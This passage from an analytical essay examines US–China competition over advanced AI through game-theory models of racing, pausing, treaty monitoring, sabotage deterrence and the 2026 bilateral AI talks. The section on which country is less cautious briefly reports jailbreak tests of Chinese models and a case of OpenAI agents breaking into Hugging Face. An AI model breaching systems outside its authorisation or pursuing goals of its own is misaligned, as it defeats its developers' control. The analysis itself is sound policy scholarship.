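| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
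| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The top row shows both games that popular arguments confuse. Two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the harm from a catastrophe below 1.6, and in a trust dilemma if they put it between 1.6 and 8.9. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore holds for closely matched states that fear a catastrophe enough, but not for every race.

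### Why a leader might pause while the follower races

The fifth column shows the case that a cautious state fears most, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion" because the follower exploits the leader's restraint. By their formulas, it arises only when the gap is above about 0.134. At that gap, the leader would win 79 per cent of races if both states made the same choice. Pausing sets the leader back 0.15 in capability, so it needs a lead of roughly that size to pause and still have an even chance of winning.

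A leading state can do slightly better by pausing even when the follower is racing. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and both states assign catastrophe a payoff of −2. If the leader races too, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.45. If the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent and the follower's roughly triples. But catastrophe can then happen only if the follower wins, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.7 per cent and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.51.

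The follower has no such reason to hold back. If it paused as well, it would have a 12 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. Racing raises its chance of winning to 38 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.21, after allowing for the damage its own AI might do.

Both states in this example fear a catastrophe equally. They behave differently because only the leader has a probable victory to protect. Being behind can therefore be enough to make a competitor less cautious, even if it is no more reckless by temperament or ideology. If the United States fell behind China, it would face the same temptation to take more risk.

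The follower would pause if it rated the harm from a catastrophe above 3.6. That threshold would be lower if losing were less bad, dropping to 2.2 with a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1. If second place were worth about 80 per cent as much as first, the follower would pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the loss of the prize. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 also lowers the threshold, from 3.6 to 1.6, because cutting corners then does less to improve the odds.

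These results give some support to Anthropic's case for a lead. With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses no matter how bad it considers a catastrophe, and the racing follower wins so rarely that the risk of catastrophe is only 2.7 per cent. But the model takes the gap as given, so it leaves out any risks the leader takes to widen it.

The model fits less well with another of Anthropic's claims, that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. In the model, trust decides the outcome only when the gap is small. A follower that is far behind may want to race even if it is certain the leader will keep its word, so an agreement would also have to offer the follower a share of the benefits or make racing less likely to succeed.

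Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. States choose only once, they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends when one of them wins. The last assumption can matter a lot. In Gan's figures, a leader's pause did far less good when the follower went on to build equally powerful AI. The model also has no option between racing and taking every precaution, which is where a law requiring more alignment investment would fall.

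### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. In his model, two states can each deploy AGI, and neither becomes more cautious as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10. The AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe, and if it is not, each state suffers damage of 1,000. The state that goes first can expect

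0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 − 10 = −75

and the state that waits while its rival goes first can expect

−0.15 × 1,000 = −150.

Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 75. If the damage rises to 10,000, the expected payoffs become −1,425 and −1,500, and the advantage of going first is still 75. Both states suffer the same damage with the same probability, so the damage cancels out when a state compares its options.

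Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With damage of 1,000, this happens for any prize worth between about 12 and 188. With damage of 10,000, the upper limit rises to almost 1,800. When the potential catastrophe is worse, a state should expect to lose by deploying in more situations, but neither state becomes less willing to deploy.

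Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also refrains, so more destructive weapons give it a stronger reason to wait. In the AI race Tan describes, waiting protects nobody because the rival deploys anyway.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because Tan assumes that a state's restraint does not change the probability of catastrophe. In their model it does, because a leader that pauses may still win with a safe system, and if both states pause there is no catastrophe.

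Tan attributes his disagreement with a similar model, by Abraham and colleagues, to timing, since they study states deciding whether to start a race and he studies states already in one. Timing alone does not explain why his conclusions differ from those of Roussel and colleagues, because the leader in their model can prefer to pause even when it knows that the follower is racing.

Tan's own extension of his model shows how much depends on the assumption. When the two states differ in how safe their AI is, going first is better by

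own safety × prize − cost + damage × (own safety − rival's safety).

Suppose a state thinks its own AI is 90 per cent safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, and that a catastrophe would do damage of 1,000. It then expects damage of 100 if it goes first and 200 if its rival does, which adds 100 to the advantage of going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with the damage, so the people who fear a catastrophe most may be the keenest to rush, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. He cites Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people who have justified speed in this way. Trump's remark that winning would help with the risks follows the same reasoning.

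The formula can also favour waiting. If a state thinks its own AI is 80 per cent safe and its rival's 90 per cent, going first is worse than waiting by 30, and a larger catastrophe makes waiting even more attractive. A shared catastrophe therefore deters a state from going first whenever it expects its rival's AI to be safer than its own.

Tan's assumption is most plausible at the very end of a close race, when both states have a system ready and neither has time to make it safer. It is hard to defend when the leader is several months ahead, because the leader can use that time to make its own AI safer and may still win. If the assumption does hold, Tan suggests that the states share the prize. A state that would receive half the prize no matter who won would gain nothing by going first.

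### Whether winning would be decisive

Tan assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing, and the figures in the table are based on the same assumption. Rendall and colleagues review several reasons to doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Others note that brilliant designs would still have to go through procurement and production before they changed the military balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had questioned the value of a lead in their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*. One reason for doubt is that spies could soon steal whatever gave the winner its advantage.

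Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage would be decisive only if it came suddenly. If AI transformed armies gradually, as industrialisation did, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. American companies have led for years without giving the United States dominance over China, but this is only weak evidence because none of their systems has been a superintelligence.

Nobody can be confident about what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A brief lead might also be enough if the winner used it quickly. Anthropic expects governments to take only weeks to deploy new military capabilities, such as better control of drone swarms.

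Even so, these doubts weaken the case for racing, because they reduce what a state can expect to lose by coming second, while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. A state that expects to recover from second place should accept less risk to come first.

Some of the harms Anthropic fears also don't depend on who comes first. China could automate repression at home with AI that is a year behind the best American models. Anthropic says China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. It also says "race" is a misleading word because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. It still considers a lead important because the leading countries would have more influence over the rules for AI everywhere. But that influence is worth less than lasting dominance, so it justifies taking less risk.

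### Whether China is racing

A state that races because it believes its rival is racing may be mistaken, as states have been in past arms races. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, examined the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may sincerely believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when their government fears falling behind.

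Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy or technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling chips to China, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200. A government sure it was racing for lasting dominance would be unlikely to do that.

Some evidence suggests that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, though a country can compete hard in AI without that goal. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that the Chinese military hopes AI will help it surpass American forces. Alibaba has plans for superintelligence, but a company's ambitions are not a government's policy. Beijing's AI+ Initiative concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and the state, and Anthropic describes robotics as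 another Chinese priority.

A secret Chinese programme is possible, though it would need data centres that are hard to hide. The public evidence that China is competing in AI is much stronger than the evidence that it is rushing to build superintelligence.

That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was racing to dominate them. Statements about winning AI and achieving global dominance give them reason to believe this. In a trust dilemma, that belief is enough to start a race neither side wanted.

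### Which state is less cautious

The case for racing is stronger for a state that is really more careful than its rival, and each side can find evidence that it is the more careful one.

US federal regulation of AI has become more permissive. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues report that cuts to recently hired federal staff that year targeted most of the government's AI specialists, including those working on safety. California and New York have since passed their own laws on frontier AI.

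China has stronger controls over what companies release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules mostly cover content, including political content, so a model could comply and still be badly misaligned. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a revised AI safety framework that discusses loss of control, but it is not legally binding.

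Chinese companies disclose less about safety than American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures don't count unpublished safety work. American companies also vary widely, and xAI, like DeepSeek, failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment.

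Tests of Chinese models have found weak safeguards. US government testers at CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to Anthropic's summary. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than leading American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which allows users to remove any safeguards.

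These weaknesses are serious, but they concern misuse by people. A model might refuse to help a terrorist and still pursue goals of its own, or help anyone who asks and still be easy for its makers to control. The tests are therefore weak evidence about which country's developers are better at alignment.

The best-known cases of AI developers losing control of their systems have been at American companies, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be because American companies build the most capable systems and because outsiders can investigate them. If a Chinese company had a similar accident, the public might never learn of it.

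Before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, neither leader seemed interested in slowing AI development, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Trump has openly rejected the idea. Chinese leaders talk less about winning, but China could still be racing.

On this evidence, Chinese companies are less careful about misuse and less open about safety than American ones, while the US government has been more hostile to regulation than China's. This evidence doesn't show which country invests more in alignment. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, but there is no comparable figure for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If the US government raced because it believed American AI would be safer, it would be relying mostly on tests of whether models refuse bad requests. A Chinese government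 that raced for the same reason would have even less published evidence.

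## Why a party to an agreement would be tempted to cheat, and what would deter it

Neither the United States nor China can show that its own AI would be the safer one, so each has some reason to want both to slow down. An agreement to do that can fail because a state refuses to join, joins and cheats in secret, or leaves openly. Secret cheating is the most tempting, because the cheating state moves ahead while its rival stands still. A state that leaves openly warns its rival, which can then resume development at once.

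Closer inspection makes cheating harder, but it also makes the agreement more burdensome, and a state may then refuse to join or decide to leave. Gan works out when an agreement can hold despite both the temptation to cheat and the burden of inspection. In his example, a leader and a follower stop capability research for 36 months while continuing their safety research.

### What a breakout is worth

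In the example, each state values survival at 1 and strategic control, meaning the upper hand over the other state, at another 4. The states share control equally, for 2 each, unless one gets ahead and the other does not respond. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both survival and control is 10 per cent if both states pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

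The payoffs follow from these numbers:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If one breaks out and the other never responds, the first gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- The state that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
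| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A breakout doubles the risk of catastrophe, but it is still worthwhile because the winner takes the other half of strategic control. Both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, which is 1.5 less than if both had paused. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of that difference, and lower development costs account for 0.6.

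### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose the agreement provides for monitoring, which may reveal a breakout in time for the other state to respond by restarting its own programme. Both states then end up in a race worth 1.0 each. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, a state that cheats can expect

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* = 3.2 − 2.2*q*

and a state that keeps its word gets 2.5. The two are equal when *q* is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. A low chance of detection is enough because the cheating state gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

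Detection deters only if the other state would really respond. In this example it would, since restarting pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6.

The time available to detect a breakout and answer it, before the advantage is lost, is called the response window. Gan sets the window for a breakout by the follower equal to the catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start of the pause, and assumes that the leader can restart without delay. If monitoring would reveal a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383, which gives the first condition for an agreement:

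*m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*.

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, but about a third of the time one comes within the 12 months.

The second condition is that both states still gain by joining. Each pays 27*m* for monitoring in advance, and refusing to join leaves it in a race worth 1.0. It therefore joins only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0, which means

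*m* ≤ 0.056.

The cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout at the start costs each state 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, so both join. Once the window falls below about 6.9 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), monitoring frequent enough to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

The second condition also covers open departure. A state that leaves at a review and sets off a race gets 1.0, the same as if it had never joined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification reduces what a state gains by leaving suddenly, because it makes it hard to build up a large lead first. The more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a state also gives up by ending it.

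Gan's 27*m* includes only resources, but monitoring can also expose a state's secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so anyone checking the military uses would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Two states might therefore refuse monitoring even if it cost almost nothing to run.

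### Deterrence that would usually fail a test

Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of timely detection makes cheating a bad bet on average, but a state that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

Governments cannot be sure how much their rivals value victory. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 4 to a state instead of 3.2, and its other payoffs stay the same. Deterring the state then takes a 50 per cent chance of timely detection. The most monitoring that both states would pay for at the start gives 49 per cent, so they cannot reach an agreement that would deter cheating. If the rival doesn't know about the higher value and settles for a 32 per cent chance of detection, the state will join and cheat.

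A cautious government might want monitoring that would catch a breakout nine times out of ten. That takes six times as much monitoring as is needed to deter a breakout, and it would lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the state gains from the agreement.

### Why the agreement weakens with age

Both states keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts late in the pause has far more compute than one that starts early, and it reaches the level at which the leader paused sooner. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect a breakout as the pause goes on, even though the capability gap they can see stays the same. The table shows how much monitoring is then needed to deter a breakout, and what each state has left after paying for it.

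| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, each state would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. At month 24, for example, monitoring costs 1.8 and the agreement is worth only 0.70.

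A detection standard that works at first can become useless for the same reason. Suppose the parties promise to detect any breakout within a year. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, detection meets the standard, but the follower will already have been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on its terms and on how similar the two states are.

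| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

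Cheaper monitoring helps most. If its cost is halved, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before it ends.

Matched safety research helps because the follower otherwise learns about safety more slowly than the leader. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause is about a third lower if both do as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the payoffs lowers the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each state then gains less from a breakout and can accept more monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

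A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with it could begin only if monitoring were cheaper. When the two states have equal capability, any breakout immediately puts the cheating state ahead, so whether an agreement can hold depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement can hold if a lead of six months of progress is decisive, but one can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress.

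These results bear on Anthropic's claim that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond. But it may also give the leader a larger share of control in a race, which would reduce what the follower gains from an agreement and make it more tempted to cheat. When the leader's share is 60 per cent, the agreement lasts less than three months. Gan does not link the two effects, so his model doesn't show which is stronger.

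### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and he says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control. The dates show the direction of each factor's effect, but they don't predict how long a real treaty would last.

Whether an agreement holds depends most on the assumed risk of catastrophe in a race. That risk is 40 per cent in the game and 80 per cent in Gan's own simulation. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. An agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a version with a much safer race, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding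 the race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. An agreement of this kind can therefore hold only if a race is dangerous enough that both states want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that neither would resume it.

The payoff of 3.2 is also based on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the highest level of capability first, less than four months after its pause ended. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, perhaps for a military purpose.

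In Gan's game, the states decide once, at a single review, whether to comply. There is no renewal or renegotiation, and every finding is public and true. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a state that restarted because of one would set off the race the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Even good monitoring does not guarantee that states comply. Suppose the chance of timely detection is 40 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, which each state has already paid, a state that cheats while its rival complies gets a payoff of 2.32, less than the 2.5 it would get by complying. But a state that complies while its rival cheats gets only 0.76, less than the 1.0 it would get by cheating too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Monitoring has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each state still has to believe that the other intends to comply.

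### A ban compared with a duty to invest

The pause in Gan's example bans an activity, so a single forbidden training run is enough to prove that a state has broken it. A treaty could instead require both states to make their developers invest in alignment, as a domestic spending rule would. To prove a breach, a state would then have to show that the alignment work was missing or worthless.

A state could break a duty to invest in AI safety in the same ways companies could at home, by relabelling other work as safety research or spending the money wastefully, and its accounts would still be in order. Alignment research often fails even when done in good faith, so poor results wouldn't show that a state had cheated, and a rival that suspected cheating might have no evidence to show other governments.

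However, a state gains less, and more slowly, from breaking a duty to invest than from a breakout. In Gan's earlier example, tripling the safety share of compute slowed a developer by about 11 per cent, so a state that secretly skipped the increase while its rival complied would be only about six weeks ahead after a year at a steady pace. Its AI system would also be less reliable, which would endanger both states.

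Underspending brings only a small reward, so a small risk of losing the whole agreement would deter it. If it raised a state's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6, a 6 per cent risk would be enough. But the other state would lose 1.5 by ending the agreement, so it would probably tolerate such a small breach. A duty to invest therefore needs penalties milder than ending the agreement.

Gan's matched safety research combines the two kinds of obligation. The additional six and a half months depend on the follower doing work that reduces risk. If it does the research only for show, the agreement is as fragile as before. Checking the work may be worth the expense, since the agreement would still last longer than in the main example unless the cost of monitoring rose by more than 27 per cent. The ban also makes the duty easier to enforce, because a state that moves chips from safety to capability research during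 a pause breaks the ban as well, and inspectors are already looking for that. The state could still move the chips to serving customers without breaking the ban.

### Repeated dealing

Penalties short of ending an agreement are easier to find when states expect to keep dealing with each other. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that rivals can cooperate without a higher authority if the future matters enough to both. Each can then make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Gan draws on their work to suggest that repeated renewal could make a pause easier to sustain than his single review implies.

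His payoffs show roughly how likely another round must be to deter cheating. Suppose the states play the game repeatedly, without monitoring, and each learns after every round what the other did. Each pauses until the other cheats, then races from then on. A state that cheats gains 0.7 once and loses 1.5 in every later round. It has no incentive to cheat as long as the chance of another round is always at least 32 per cent. This equals the detection threshold because the cheating state again risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

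The threat of losing future cooperation does not deter a state that can win for good by breaking out, because it would have no later round to worry about. A fixed end date causes a similar problem, since neither state has future cooperation to lose in the last round. Repeated dealing therefore does little to prevent the breakout that a cautious state fears most. It works better for enforcing a duty to invest in safety, because a state that underspends for a year gains only a few weeks and the other state has time to respond.

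The simplest reciprocal strategy is tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Copying works badly for alignment because a state that answers its rival's underspending by cutting its own alignment investment makes its own systems more dangerous and adds to the risk for both. It would do better to withhold something else the rival wants, such as chips, shared safety research or access to its market.

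Tit for tat also works poorly when states make mistakes. If one state wrongly concludes that the other has cheated and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. A state judging its rival's alignment research would often be guessing. To allow for this, it could ask the rival to explain a first shortfall and penalise only repeated ones, but the rival could then underspend once without penalty.

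### Threatening to sabotage a rival's projects

In Gan's game, the injured state responds to a breakout only by racing again. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a harsher response together with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. The state might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

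The threat applies to states outside an agreement too, so it could discourage a state from refusing to join or from leaving. It could also make cheating less attractive. In Gan's example, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would deter a state from a breakout if being caught left it with nothing, instead of a race worth 1.0. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence has the further advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

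Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence, including a red line that the other side can monitor. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a red line, but Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time it clearly crossed the line, it might be too late to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

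Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there would be time to act, because most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke it, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a laboratory can hand its research to AI gradually, with no single event for rivals to react to.

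Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can return to the last undamaged one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China constantly sabotage each other and both keep advancing, but more slowly. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, says neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to hide, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

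Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier argued that even perfectly effective sabotage might not deter a state. The result would be much the same whether the state gave in to the threat and stopped its programme or lost it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend resources on protection. That is a more modest aim than preventing a breakout, but sabotage that only delays a rival lengthens what Gan calls the response window, which could still help an agreement survive.

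Mazarr worries most that MAIM could lead to war. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race itself and that clear warnings and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

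In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, and doubt that a victim could reliably tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the victim doesn't need to know, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever carries it out. But knowing would matter if the victim might otherwise retaliate against the wrong country.

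The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden them so that no attack could succeed, and to promise not to attack China's. Under MAIM, each side avoids hardening its projects so much that the other would see it as escalation. Yet a leader needs tight security to stop spies from stealing its models, and a rival might mistake that security for preparation for a breakout. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became secure against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only military threats would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

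Hendrycks and Khoja ultimately see threats as a route to agreements that states can verify. They argue that governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, which the fear of sabotage would give them. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry it out. He would start with what a state can already monitor from outside, such as the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in large data centres. Red lines on these activities would come much earlier and leave more time to respond, but would also delay some of AI's benefits.

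## What has been agreed and proposed on AI, and what inspectors could check

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to inspections or to limits on what their companies may build. Researchers have proposed much more ambitious agreements, but those would work only if each state could check what the other did with its chips and its researchers.

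### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks began in Geneva in May 2024 and produced modest results, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda through trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

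China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item covers AI in three sentences. In it, the two countries set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November, and promise a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the American title, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the sense researchers use.

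Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

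The channel could still help prevent a false alarm from setting off a race. If one state saw worrying activity at the other's data centres, it could ask for an explanation before restarting its own programme. The channel would do little against a deliberate breakout, because a cheating state would be unlikely to report itself.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, worked on the channel before the summit. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is the closest the dialogue comes to alignment investment, but neither state would have to use the better tests it learned about. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment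 to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. He gave two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A strike by a single drone would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second.

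China's account of the meeting does not settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even a precise version would cover only how armies use AI and would not limit how developers train it.

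Neither leader sounded ready to go further. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the day the two leaders met. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

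Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged the two governments to discuss slowing down. Neither government's list of results mentions a slowdown, spending on alignment, a limit on training, a declaration of compute or any form of inspection. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

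China has also said that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but that it is willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The case for optimism is that regular contact between officials may outlast the goodwill between Trump and Xi. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

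### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

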